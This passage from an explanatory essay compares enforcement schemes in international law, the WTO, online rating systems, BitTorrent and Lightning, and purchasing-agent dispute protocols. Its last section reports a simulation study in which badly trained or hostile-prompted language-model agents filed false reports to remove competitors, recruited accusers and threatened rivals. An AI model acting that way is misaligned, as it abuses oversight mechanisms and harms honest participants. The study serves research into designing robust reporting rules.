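3. **Notice.** It must announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. Urgent steps can come first, such as freezing assets that the violator could otherwise move out of reach.
4. **Proportionality.** The countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake.
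5. **Reversibility.** As far as possible, the injured state must choose a measure that lets it resume performance later.
6. **Termination.** It must stop once the violator has complied. It must also stop if the breach has ended and a court with power to bind both sides has the case.

Under these conditions, a state may use countermeasures to withhold what it owes another state, but only to induce that state to comply. Unfriendly acts that breach no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, do not need this justification.

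The injured state judges the breach for itself, but if it is wrong, its countermeasure is itself a breach. This discourages it from inventing complaints, provided that somebody eventually checks them. A countermeasure can also be unlawful even when the complaint is sound. Hungary agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube with Czechoslovakia and later refused to finish its part. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary's refusal was an unjustified breach, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

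Tribunals don't require retaliation to match the breach exactly. In the 1970s, France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on its flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States ordered Air France to stop its flights to Los Angeles, which would have cost the French side more than the refusal cost the American side. The arbitrators still found the response not clearly disproportionate, because the principle at stake mattered to American air policy as a whole. They admitted that they could judge proportionality only very approximately.

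### Obligations that no breach excuses

States must honour some obligations whatever the other side has done. A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force. Nor may it violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty. The Vienna Convention likewise forbids states to suspend provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties.

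The International Law Commission gives two reasons why reciprocity does not suit human rights. A government would be very unlikely to persuade another to stop torturing prisoners by torturing its own. A state also owes these duties to more than one other state, so no single state can release it from them. The people who would suffer from retaliation in kind have usually done nothing wrong, and limiting states to such responses would encourage a violator to commit outrages that the injured state could not decently copy.

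This leaves a gap when a government abuses its own citizens, because there may be no injured state in the usual sense. States have sometimes acted anyway, as when the United States embargoed trade with Uganda in 1978. The Commission found the practice too limited to settle whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, and Article 54 leaves the question open. A system that relies on counterparties to enforce obligations therefore needs a separate way to enforce obligations whose beneficiaries cannot respond.

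Two further exclusions protect the means of resolving the dispute. A state taking countermeasures must still follow any dispute procedure it has agreed to and respect the inviolability of diplomats, who would otherwise be targets for retaliation whenever relations soured. In the dataset trade, the equivalent rule would let the buyer suspend payment but not withhold its delivery logs from the arbitrator.

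### How the World Trade Organization licenses retaliation

Treaties can replace the general rules with stricter ones. The European Union's treaties rule out unilateral countermeasures between members. The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows retaliation, but only after a judgment and with permission. Its procedure runs as follows:

1. **Complaint.** A member that believes another has broken a trade agreement asks for consultations, which normally last up to 60 days.
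2. **Panel.** If they fail, the complainant can have a panel, usually of three people, decide whether there was a breach. The agreement also gives either side a right of appeal to a standing Appellate Body. The ruling becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts it. Adoption is automatic unless every member objects.
3. **Time to comply.** The losing state gets a reasonable period to change its policy, with 15 months as a guideline. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, a further panel can decide.
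4. **Arbitration on the amount.** If the loser does not comply, the complainant can propose to withdraw trade benefits of a stated annual value. The loser may challenge the figure, and arbitrators then limit it to the harm that the breach continues to cause.
5. **Retaliation.** The Dispute Settlement Body authorises the complainant to suspend benefits up to that amount. The complainant may use the authorisation or not.

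The injured state therefore monitors compliance and imposes sanctions, but other people judge whether a breach occurred and how large the sanction can be. Only the injured state is permitted to retaliate, and it is not obliged to.

The procedure can work well between large economies. In March 2002 the United States raised tariffs on steel. It lost the resulting case, and in December 2003, when the European Union was ready to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, it withdrew the tariffs. But the American steel industry had been protected for about 20 months, and the United States paid no compensation for that period. Retaliation covers only continuing harm, so a state can gain from a breach if it stops just before the sanction begins.

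### Antigua's win against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American laws shut its internet gambling companies out of the US market. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States could in principle ban remote gambling to protect public morals, but had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. The deadline for compliance passed in 2006, and a further panel found that nothing had changed.

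Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put the harm at $500,000. In December 2007, the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Tariffs would have been nearly useless as retaliation because Antigua imported only about $180 million a year from the United States, which Antigua put at less than 0.02 per cent of American exports. Even stopping all these imports would hardly have affected the American economy, but it would have deprived Antiguans of many of the goods they bought.

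The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its obligations to protect American copyrights, trademarks and patents. This was a better sanction because cheap copies would benefit Antiguans and annoy influential American industries. Under Farrell and Maskin's theory, a sanction should likewise hurt the violator without hurting the victim. Members gave the final authorisation in 2013, and Antigua announced plans for a website selling American works without paying royalties, but it did not carry them out. Antigua is a small country that depends on American tourists and banks, and retaliating could have put that business at risk.

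Meanwhile, the United States had announced that it would withdraw its promise to open the gambling market. WTO rules required it to offer compensation to affected members, and it reached settlements with the European Union, Japan, Canada and others, but not with Antigua. The impartial ruling in Antigua's favour had not given it any more power over the United States.

### Lending strength to the weak

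*The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999) models this problem with three countries. In the simplest version, A imports only from B, B only from C, and C only from A. Suppose a tariff raises the importer's payoff by 1 a year and lowers the exporter's by 3. If A taxes B's goods, B cannot retaliate with a tariff of its own because it buys nothing from A. Under counterparty enforcement, all three countries therefore impose tariffs, and each ends up 2 a year worse off than under free trade.

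However, C can punish A by permanently taxing A's goods once A has taxed B's. A then gains 1 every year from the breach but loses 3 every year after the first. A does not benefit from the breach if 3δ is at least 1, so a discount factor of 1/3 is enough to deter it, the same as for two agents that trade every week. But C gains 1 a year from the punishment, so it has an incentive to believe any accusation against A. Somebody other than C should therefore verify the breach. In Maggi's model, an institution with no power of its own does this and tells everyone the result.

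B could instead pay A to keep its market open. Such payments help, but they too are promises that either side can break. With δ at 0.5, A will refrain from taxing B only if B pays at least 2 a year, and B will keep paying no more than 1.5 a year. Payments solve the problem only when δ is at least 0.58.

Maggi also found that third parties add nothing when every pair of countries is evenly matched. They double the punishment, but a country that expects both partners to punish it may as well cheat both, which doubles the gain. The result differs from the earlier example of 20 agents, in which general exclusion was far more effective than withholding by the victim, because those agents met one partner at a time and could not cheat everyone at once. A state can raise all its tariffs on the same day.

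Even when power is unequal, the model supports only limited help from third parties. They should threaten the smallest sanction that works, and only when a strong country has wronged a weak one, because a strong victim can look after itself. Monitors sometimes make mistakes, so a harsher sanction than necessary will occasionally do needless damage. As the number of countries grows, the share each must contribute becomes negligible.

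The evidence that such pressure works is weaker than the theory behind it. Maggi acknowledged that WTO members had never imposed explicit collective sanctions. He pointed to disputes in which a strong country had given way to a weaker one, and argued that an implicit threat might have deterred worse abuses. In 1951, for instance, members threatened severe collective action over American dairy quotas that hurt the Netherlands. In the later Antigua case, the strong country did not give way. Mexico proposed in 2002 that a state unable to use its right to retaliate should be able to transfer it to another, but members never adopted the proposal.

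### Exclusion as law enforcement

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that legal systems have long enforced rules by denying violators the benefits of cooperation. This is their reply to critics, who often argue that international law isn't really law because no police force stands behind it. In medieval Iceland, the assembly had no officers to carry out a sentence of outlawry, so it left this to individuals, who mostly refused to deal with the outlaw. WTO retaliation works similarly. A state that ignores a ruling loses some of its legal protection, and the complainant may treat it worse than the rules normally allow.

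Hathaway and Shapiro classify such systems by five choices:

- whether states may exclude the violator or must do so
- whether a body has to find a breach first
- whether the sanction withholds the same kind of benefit as the breach did
- whether it must be proportional to the breach
- whether third parties take part

They argue that designers make these choices in response to particular problems. If exclusion hurts the states that carry it out, it should be mandatory. If states would be too eager to exclude others, the rules should require a prior judgment or a proportional sanction. If the victim's response is ineffective, third parties should join in.

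In 1992 the UN Security Council required all states to cut air links with Libya, stop selling it arms and reduce diplomatic contacts until it complied with demands that followed the bombing of two airliners. Libya eventually handed over two suspects for trial, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. This counts in favour of mandatory community enforcement, but the process took over a decade. Any of the Council's five permanent members could also have vetoed the sanctions, so this kind of enforcement is not available against them or their close allies.

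*Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011), a reply on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argued that exclusion gets its force from states' dependence on one another. That explanation fits the Antigua case better than exclusion alone does, because the United States hardly depended on Antigua. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves say that one limit of outcasting is that it favours the powerful over the weak.

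### Retaliation without an accepted judge

The WTO's appeal system stopped working in December 2019, when its Appellate Body had too few members left to hear a case. The United States had blocked new appointments for years, complaining that the body's members exceeded their authority. Any WTO member could do this because appointments required consensus. Panels still hear disputes, but a state that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which now has no members. The ruling then never becomes binding, and the complainant cannot obtain permission to retaliate.

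Since 2020, a group that includes the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and Australia has had a substitute appeals process, in which members agree to take appeals to arbitrators from a pool they have chosen in advance. In 2022 the arbitrators decided a case about Colombian duties on frozen chips, and in 2025 they decided one about Chinese patent litigation. The arrangement binds only its members, and the United States has not joined. The European Union has also given itself the power to retaliate without WTO permission when it wins before a panel and the loser blocks the case by appealing.

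In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security. China called them disguised protection for American industry, which would have entitled it to respond, and imposed its own tariffs on American goods. One panel found in 2022 that the American tariffs broke WTO rules, and another found in 2023 that the Chinese tariffs did too. Each loser appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so neither ruling took effect. Both governments could therefore go on describing their own tariffs as justified, much as two agents that disagree about a lost file can each believe they are responding to the other's default.

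In April 2025, the United States announced new tariffs on nearly all its trading partners. China retaliated, and within days the American rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese rate on American goods 125 per cent. In May the two countries agreed to cut both rates sharply. Most other countries did not retaliate. The European Union prepared countermeasures, suspended them, and in July accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. The responses varied with each party's capacity to withstand a trade war, and no arbitrator limited retaliation to the harm suffered.

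The missing appeal court does not explain all of this. The United States had ignored Antigua's victory while the Appellate Body was still working, and a government determined to raise tariffs might have ignored another ruling. Smaller states may also have been right to avoid retaliation that would have hurt them more than it hurt the United States. The most effective legal check came from the United States' own Supreme Court, which ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. The government then used other statutes to impose new tariffs.

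## Online platforms and automated protocols

Fear of retaliation may have kept Antigua from using the sanction it had won, and for years the same fear kept many eBay buyers from complaining about bad sellers. The owner of an online marketplace can very quickly change who can sanction whom, which lets economists compare behaviour before and after the change. In some software protocols, a program also carries out the sanction.

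### eBay's two-sided ratings

From 2000, the buyer and seller in each eBay sale could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published every rating immediately. The victim of a bad sale could therefore report it, and other traders could decide whether to deal with the person responsible. Buyers usually paid before the goods were sent, so sellers had most of the opportunities to cheat. But a seller who received a negative rating could give one in return, which could reduce the buyer's own sales later, since about 65 per cent of traders had both bought and sold.

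Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 completed sales in seven countries. When both parties left a bad rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took three days if the buyer's rating was positive. The correlation between the two parties' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

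Openly hostile exchanges were rare, at about 1 per cent of the sales that both parties rated. The threat of them did more damage, because buyers stayed silent or waited for the seller to rate first. Two-thirds of users in one of the samples had a perfect record, yet a separate study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent of sales. Reciprocity was also useful, because the hope of a good rating in return encouraged people to rate satisfactory sales. Sellers left a rating 87 per cent of the time if the buyer had already left one, and 51 per cent otherwise.

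In spring 2007 eBay added a second set of ratings that only buyers could give. Buyers gave one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, delivery speed and delivery charges. The site showed only averages, and only after a seller had received at least ten ratings, so the seller could not tell who had given which rating. When a buyer gave one star on average and an open negative rating, the seller gave a negative rating in return with probability 0.468. The probability was 0.004 when the buyer gave one star on average but an open positive rating.

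Suppose that a dissatisfied buyer gains 0.2 from warning others and loses 1 from a retaliatory rating. An open complaint then carries an expected loss of about 0.47, so the buyer keeps quiet, while a hidden complaint carries almost none. In practice, about 15 per cent of the buyers who gave the lowest hidden star rating also left a positive open rating.

### Taking away the seller's sanction

In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. It had announced in January that sellers were leaving retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 users before and after the change. They measured sellers' conduct by the anonymous star ratings, whose rules had stayed the same.

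The average star rating had been flat before the change and began to rise straight after it. It rose by 0.058 from 4.71, which would have lifted a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th because eBay's ratings were so bunched together. Sellers with below-median ratings improved by 0.090 and the rest by 0.032. Sellers did not leave the site any faster than before. Klein and colleagues also read 470 complaints from earlier sales, of which 43 per cent mentioned poor communication, 38 per cent an item that never arrived and 18 per cent an item in poor condition. Most sellers could have fixed these problems without much effort or expense, which may be why they improved instead of leaving.

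Klein and colleagues had no comparable market without the change to use as a control group, but they checked several other explanations, including changes to eBay's listings and the state of the economy, and found none that fitted the data. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, also found that the market improved after May 2008, but attributed 49 to 77 per cent of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share. The two studies therefore differ on whether honest ratings mainly deterred bad service or mainly helped buyers avoid it, but both found that buyers did better once sellers could no longer punish them for complaining.

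eBay could disarm its sellers because they had other protection. A seller whose buyer didn't pay still had the goods, though it had wasted time and probably lost a fee. In a market where either side can cheat the other badly, the same rule would leave one of them without a remedy. It also gives buyers some power to extort, since a buyer can demand a discount in return for not leaving a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues heard anecdotes of this kind from sellers, but judged the problem much smaller than cheating by sellers.

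Researchers tested the star ratings in a laboratory before eBay adopted them. In each round, a seller auctioned an item to three bidders and then chose its quality, from 0 to 100 per cent. With open two-way ratings, the 64 participants achieved 47 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Adding a rating that only buyers could give increased the gains by 27 per cent. Hiding both ratings until each party had decided whether to rate the other increased the gains by 16 per cent, but this could have been chance. The experimenters transferred every payment automatically, so buyers couldn't cheat. The experiment therefore could not measure what honest sellers lose when they can't warn one another about bad buyers.

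### Revealing both reviews at once

Airbnb hosts let strangers into their homes, so they need to know about bad guests as much as guests need to know about bad hosts. Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms also use ratings to remove bad actors, so a user can lose access to the site because of a bad review. Airbnb therefore looked for a way to stop retaliation while letting both sides complain.

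Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as it arrived. In a large experiment, it hid reviews for some users until both parties had reviewed each other or 14 days had passed since checkout. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* that this reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. It also produced more reviews, which they attribute partly to people wanting to see what the other side had written. Boston University's article *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* adds that the reviews came in faster.

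Earlier evidence suggested that hiding ratings could reduce participation. When RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, began hiding ratings until both sides had rated or a deadline had passed, the correlation between the two parties' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, according to Bolton and colleagues. But the programmers also received fewer ratings than before. The Airbnb result is more reliable because Airbnb ran both rules at the same time, while the RentACoder study compared ratings before and after the change.

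However, Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that better reviews made bad hosts or guests less common. The change in ratings may have been too small to affect many people's choice of where to stay. The rule is still easy to apply to two agents that monitor each other, since a marketplace could collect both parties' reports on a trade before showing either. This would protect a small buyer from a retaliatory report, but not from a large seller that refuses to deal with the buyer again.

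### BitTorrent and the client that gave as little as possible

Ratings leave the sanction to human readers. BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files that the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, leaves it to a program on each user's computer. The program divides a file into pieces, and users who are downloading it send one another the pieces they already have. Uploading uses up bandwidth, so each user would prefer to download without giving anything back. The standard program discourages this in four steps:

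1. It measures how fast each of the other users has recently been sending it data.
2. Every ten seconds, it picks the few that have sent the most, usually three or four, and divides its upload capacity equally among them.
3. It refuses to upload to the others for the time being, which BitTorrent's designers call choking.
4. Every 30 seconds, it picks one other user at random and uploads to it regardless, which gives newcomers a chance and may reveal a better partner.

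Each program enforces the other's obligations by withholding its own contribution. Nobody has to keep records of past conduct or report free riders to others, and each program can observe its own download speed without error.

A BitTorrent user's program uploads to the partners that send it the most and divides its capacity equally among them, so a partner that already has a place gains nothing by sending more. Suppose user A can upload 40 units a second to four partners, and sending A more than 4 units is enough to become one of them. A partner that sends 10 units receives 10 in return, and so does a partner that sends 5. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues wrote a client called BitTyrant to exploit this, which they describe in *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007). BitTyrant estimates the least it must send each user to get uploads in return, and how much that user will send back.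 It then favours the users who return the most for each unit it sends. If a user stops reciprocating, BitTyrant offers it 20 per cent more. If the user has reciprocated for three rounds in a row, BitTyrant offers 10 per cent less.

On real downloads, BitTyrant gave a client with a modest connection a median speed gain of 70 per cent. It broke no rule, since BitTorrent did not specify how much a user had to upload. The gain came from users with fast connections, who had been uploading far more than they needed to. When every user ran BitTyrant and withheld upload capacity that did not speed up their own downloads, average performance fell.

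Another client, BitThief, uploaded nothing. It connected to as many users as possible and got its data from the random uploads in the fourth step and from users who had finished downloading but were still sharing. It could often finish a download in reasonable time. A free rider can exploit any rule that is generous to newcomers by posing as a newcomer.

Levin, LaCurts and colleagues (2008) argued in *BitTorrent Is an Auction* that a program should divide its capacity in proportion to what each partner sends. A partner that halves its contribution then receives roughly half as much, so there is no threshold it can aim just to meet. Some private file-sharing groups instead recorded how much each member uploaded in total and expelled those who gave too little. These groups, much like the diamond dealers' club, have a central record-keeper and a membership that is hard to replace. If a rule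 compares partners only by rank, agents that optimise will probably find the least they can give, so an obligation between them should state an amount.

### Lightning, where the victim takes everything

Lightning is a network for making fast payments in bitcoin. It contains perhaps the clearest case of automated counterparty enforcement, because the party that suffers the breach also imposes the penalty, and the rules of the Bitcoin network make the penalty stick. Two parties who expect to pay each other often open a channel:

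1. They lock up money, say 10 units, in an account on the Bitcoin blockchain that needs both signatures.
2. For each payment, they sign a new division of the 10 units and keep it to themselves. Each holds a signed transaction that would close the channel on those terms.
3. Each then gives the other a secret that cancels its previous transaction.
4. Either party can close the channel at any time by publishing its latest transaction. It must wait before it can spend its own share, usually between a day and two weeks.
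5. If the published transaction was a cancelled one, the other party can use the secret to take all 10 units before the wait is over.

Suppose that a buyer's balance was once 8 and that after several purchases it is 3, which leaves the seller with 7. The buyer can cheat by publishing the old division. If the seller does not notice in time, the buyer gets 8. If the seller does, the buyer gets nothing. With a detection probability of *p*, cheating does not pay if

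8(1 − *p*) ≤ 3, which means *p* ≥ 0.625.

The seller's threat is credible, unlike threats that depend on anger. The seller gets 10, minus a transaction fee, if it responds to the old transaction, but only 2 if it does nothing. The seller also doesn't need a judge, because the secret proves that the buyer had cancelled that division, and any computer on the Bitcoin network can check it.

To deter cheating, the probability of detection must be at least 1 minus the ratio of the cheat's current balance to the old one. This minimum rises as the current balance falls. A buyer whose current balance is 0 risks only the fee by publishing the old division, and may gain from it unless the seller is certain to notice. Lightning's designers addressed this by requiring each party to keep a minimum amount, called the channel reserve, in its own balance. The suggested reserve in the specification is 1 per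 cent of the channel. The table shows how much the reserve helps when the old balance was 8.

| Cheat's current balance | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 (a reserve of 10 per cent) | 87.5% |
| 0.1 (a reserve of 1 per cent) | 98.75% |
| 0 | 100% |

A reserve of 1 per cent is therefore an effective deterrent only if detection is nearly certain. A larger reserve would deter more but, like escrow deposits, would tie up money the parties could otherwise spend. A new channel may start with all the money on one side and no reserve on the other. This is harmless at first because the party with no money has no earlier, higher balance to go back to.

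### Watchtowers

A seller whose computer is switched off for longer than the waiting period can't respond, but it can hire a watchtower, a service that watches the blockchain for it. Each time the parties cancel a division, the seller sends the tower an encrypted penalty transaction, which the tower can unlock only if the buyer publishes that division. Until then the tower learns nothing about the balances. It can't steal the money, because the seller has already signed a transaction that fixes where the money goes. The seller has delegated monitoring and sending the penalty, but keeps control of what the penalty is.

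Several towers can watch the same channel, and only one has to respond. If each independently misses a fifth of breaches, two together miss 4 per cent and three miss 0.8 per cent, so it would take three to make the 1 per cent reserve effective. But as with jurors, independence is doubtful. In October 2022 an unusual Bitcoin transaction exposed a bug in lnd, a widely used Lightning program, and computers running it could not read new blocks until their owners updated it. If a seller and three towers had all been running lnd, they would all have missed a breach during that time.

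It is also hard to pay towers in a way that gives them a reason to work. Like Alechina and colleagues' monitors, a tower paid a share of the penalties earns nothing if it deters cheating. A fixed fee removes that problem but gives the tower no reason to keep watching. McCorry, Bakshi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Pisa* that the tower should sign a receipt for each job and put down a deposit, which it loses if its customer can show that it failed to act. In the example, the buyer gains 5 by cheating successfully and would pay a tower up to 5 to do nothing, so the deposit has to be larger than 5. If one deposit covers a thousand customers, it has to exceed the total that all their counterparties could offer.

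### Penalties in practice, deserved and undeserved

BitMEX Research (2019), in *Lightning Network (Part 3)*, identified 241 penalty transactions, worth 2.22 bitcoins, since the network started in late 2017, so victims do carry out the threat. The count is weak evidence of how well the threat deters cheating, because outsiders cannot tell an old division of the funds that nobody challenges from an ordinary closure, and so nobody knows how many cheats succeeded. Some of the 241 may also have been accidents or developers' tests.

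Users can incur the penalty by accident. A user whose computer crashes may restore last week's backup and publish the outdated balance it contains in good faith. In 2019 a user reported losing about 4 bitcoins in this way, more than all the penalties that BitMEX Research had counted. The other party has no reason to show mercy, since it keeps the money, and its software may claim the penalty before anyone can explain. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the breach. Publishing a balance that is out of date by a hundredth of a unit incurs the same penalty as publishing one that is out of date by 5 units. International lawyers would call that disproportionate, and the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons increase with the seriousness of the breach.

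Programmers have reduced the danger without changing the penalty. When a program that has lost its records reconnects, it can now report the loss and ask the other party to close the channel at the latest balance. Its user must then trust the other party when cheating would be easiest, though that party can't be sure how much was lost.

Eltoo, a scheme that Decker, Russell and Osuntokun published in 2018, removes the penalty altogether. If one party publishes an old division of the funds, the other publishes a newer one, which replaces it. Honest mistakes and attempted thefts then both cost only a fee. With a fee of 0.1 and a possible gain of 5, a cheat would try whenever its chance of success was above 2 per cent. The scheme also needed a change to Bitcoin's rules. Designers of agent systems face the same choice between harsh and mild penalties, and harsh automatic ones suit breaches that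 hardly ever happen by accident.

### Disputes between purchasing agents

Lightning can enforce a balance because both parties have signed it, but it cannot check whether the dataset the buyer paid for was any good. Software agents that shop for people and companies already pay through several competing protocols, most of which do little to address complaints about quality. According to a pre-launch version of the Legal Context Protocol's website, payment protocols such as x402 transfer the money and commerce protocols such as AP2 handle the checkout, but neither kind resolves disputes over the terms.

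What happens next depends largely on how the agent paid. If it used a card, the agent's owner can ask the bank to reverse the payment, the seller can contest this, and the card network's rules determine who bears the loss. The owner monitors the seller and complains, but an outsider judges the dispute. If the agent paid in a digital currency through x402, the transfer is normally final, so the owner has to persuade the seller to refund it or go to court.

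On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, launched the Legal Context Protocol together with the technology company Integra Ledger. The press release, which Cejvan (2026) reprints in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, presents it as an open standard for "trust, consent, and recourse". The idea is that an agent should be able to find the other side's legal terms, check that they are genuine and link them to a particular purchase, as the association explains in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*

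That addresses a gap the association had described in two earlier papers. Its introduction to *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* argues that commercial law relies on knowing who is taking part, what they intended and whom to hold responsible, and that AI agents fit none of these assumptions neatly. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (April 2026) covers consent and what counts as a trustworthy record of a deal. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* reports the companies' claim that a deal between two agents today typically has no verifiable terms, no defined jurisdiction and no clear route to a remedy.

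In the dataset trade, the seller might publish terms that set the number of missing rows that counts as a breach, the buyer's deadline for complaining and the arbitrator. The buyer's agent would accept them before it paid, and both sides would keep a record that neither could later change. The terms would supply the public definition of wrongs that Hadfield and Weingast recommend, although only for one contract at a time. The more advanced level on the Legal Context Protocol site adds connections to dispute resolution and escrow. The protocol would not need its own penalty, because courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award against the person or company behind an agent.

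The launch documents describe a design and don't show that agents have taken a dispute through the protocol. No figures on completed cases seem to be public. The press release's figure of 15 trillion dollars in business purchases through AI agents is a forecast for 2028 by the research firm Gartner. When the association's president, Bridget McCormack, appeared on a lawyers' podcast in July, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) still introduced the legal infrastructure for such deals as an open question. The association has an interest in the answer, because it helps run the standard and sells arbitration. Buyers and sellers would be safer if the terms could name any competent arbitrator.

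Cost may be a harder obstacle than law. Few people would pay a human arbitrator to decide a dispute over ten credits' worth of data. In late 2025 the association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its decisions. Something similar could make small claims affordable, but construction companies that choose this procedure are very different from anonymous agents trading thousands of times a day.

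*ADRP*, a draft proposal by Stone (2026), defines the messages that two agents would exchange when one of them contests a deal, and the stages the dispute would go through. It rejects the assumption that a valid cryptographic proof shows that a party has kept its contract. For example, a file's hash can match even if the file is worthless. Stone, who works for SwarmSync.AI, submitted the draft independently to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires in March 2027.

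## Experiments with artificial agents

The dispute procedures for purchasing agents are too new to have produced evidence, so most of what researchers know about enforcement among artificial agents comes from simulations. Early simulations used simple programs with fixed tendencies. Recent ones use language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each model receives a description of the situation and chooses an action.

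### Simulated norms before language models

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated groups of 20 agents that could break a norm to benefit themselves while harming the others. Each agent had a level of boldness, which determined how readily it broke the norm when others might see, and a level of vengefulness, which determined how often it punished a violation it saw. Each punishment took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the violator, and agents with higher scores left more offspring. Vengeful agents tended to die out because they lost points by punishing, and bold agents then spread. Axelrod next let agents also punish second-order free riders, those who saw a violation and ignored it. This gave the free riders a reason to punish violations, and the norm took hold in all five runs.

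José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's program in 2005. They got the opposite results when they ran it for longer, slightly changed some of its parameters or replaced some of its arbitrary assumptions. Punishing non-punishers can stabilise a norm, but Axelrod's five short runs were poor evidence that it usually does.

In 2021, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues experimented with agents that learned by trial and error from rewards. Every agent could see all the sanctions in its group and learned from them to predict which behaviour the others would punish, whereas Hadfield and Weingast's buyers read a public list of wrongs. Norms emerged, and under some conditions they made the group better off. But the researchers had built in a motive to punish whatever the group punished, so the experiment doesn't show that self-interested agents would punish others at a loss to themselves.

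### Agents that report their competitors

Axelrod's agents punished only violations they had seen, so nobody could invent one. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, made false accusations possible in three simulations, each lasting 15 rounds:

- **Marketing.** Agents post advertisements on a social network and compete for the votes of simulated users.
- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and the one whose answer more users prefer earns a point.
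- **Fishing.** Agents decide how much to catch from a shared lake. The fish breed, but overfishing can ruin the lake for everyone.

Each simulation had norms adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half the agents in each population were inclined to comply. Ye and Steinhardt produced the non-compliant half in two ways. They gave some models extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which was unrelated to the simulations, because earlier researchers had found that such training makes models misbehave more widely. They gave other models a hostile prompt, in three strengths. The mildest was an instruction to win at all costs, a stronger one contained a hint about misusing the reporting system, and the most explicit was an instruction to use reports as a weapon.

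Any agent could report another to the platform, and under the simplest rule, a single report removed its target for the rest of the run. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed a much larger share of false reports than compliant agents, although their training had never mentioned reports. Compliant agents were removed almost as fast as non-compliant ones. Only the badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, and a few tried to recruit other agents as accusers or threatened rivals.

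In the fishing simulation, the same badly trained agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. An advertiser benefits from removing any rival, honest or not, but a fisher benefits most from removing whoever is overfishing. This is plausible, though removing a restrained fisher would also leave some extra fish for the rest. The explanation also didn't hold for agents with a hostile prompt. Even those told only to win filed false reports freely, and within three rounds most of the fishers were gone.

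The contrast between advertisers and fishers supports letting the victim of a breach monitor it. Unlike a competitor, which has a reason to accuse anyone, the victim has a reason to accuse the agent responsible. But this advantage disappears if the victim gains from the accusation itself.

Some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may have been accurate. They used a language model to classify which agents had broken the norms. Its results matched those of a more expensive model for 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and the cheaper model tended to miss violations. Such errors probably don't explain the main result, because they would have affected reports by compliant agents too. More bad training also led to more false reports, while adding competitors made no clear difference.

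### Giving less weight to unreliable reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other ways of handling reports, with removal still the only penalty:

- **Checking.** A small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Removing failed reporters.** The platform also removes any agent whose report fails the check.
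- **Reputation.** Every agent has a reliability score. The platform adds up the scores of the agents that report a target, and checks the target only when the total reaches 2/3.
- **Escalating penalties.** This works like reputation, but each false report counts more heavily than the one before.

Under the reputation rule, an agent with *v* upheld reports and *f* rejected ones has a score of

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

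A new agent therefore starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. The escalating version replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the weight of a false report. The table shows what happens to an agent that files equal numbers of accurate and false reports when *k* = 3.

| Upheld reports | Rejected reports | Reputation | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
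| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Under the simple formula, this agent's score never falls below a half, so two of its reports are always enough to put a competitor under investigation. Under the escalating formula, once it had made 20 false reports, it would need about 20 more to trigger an investigation.

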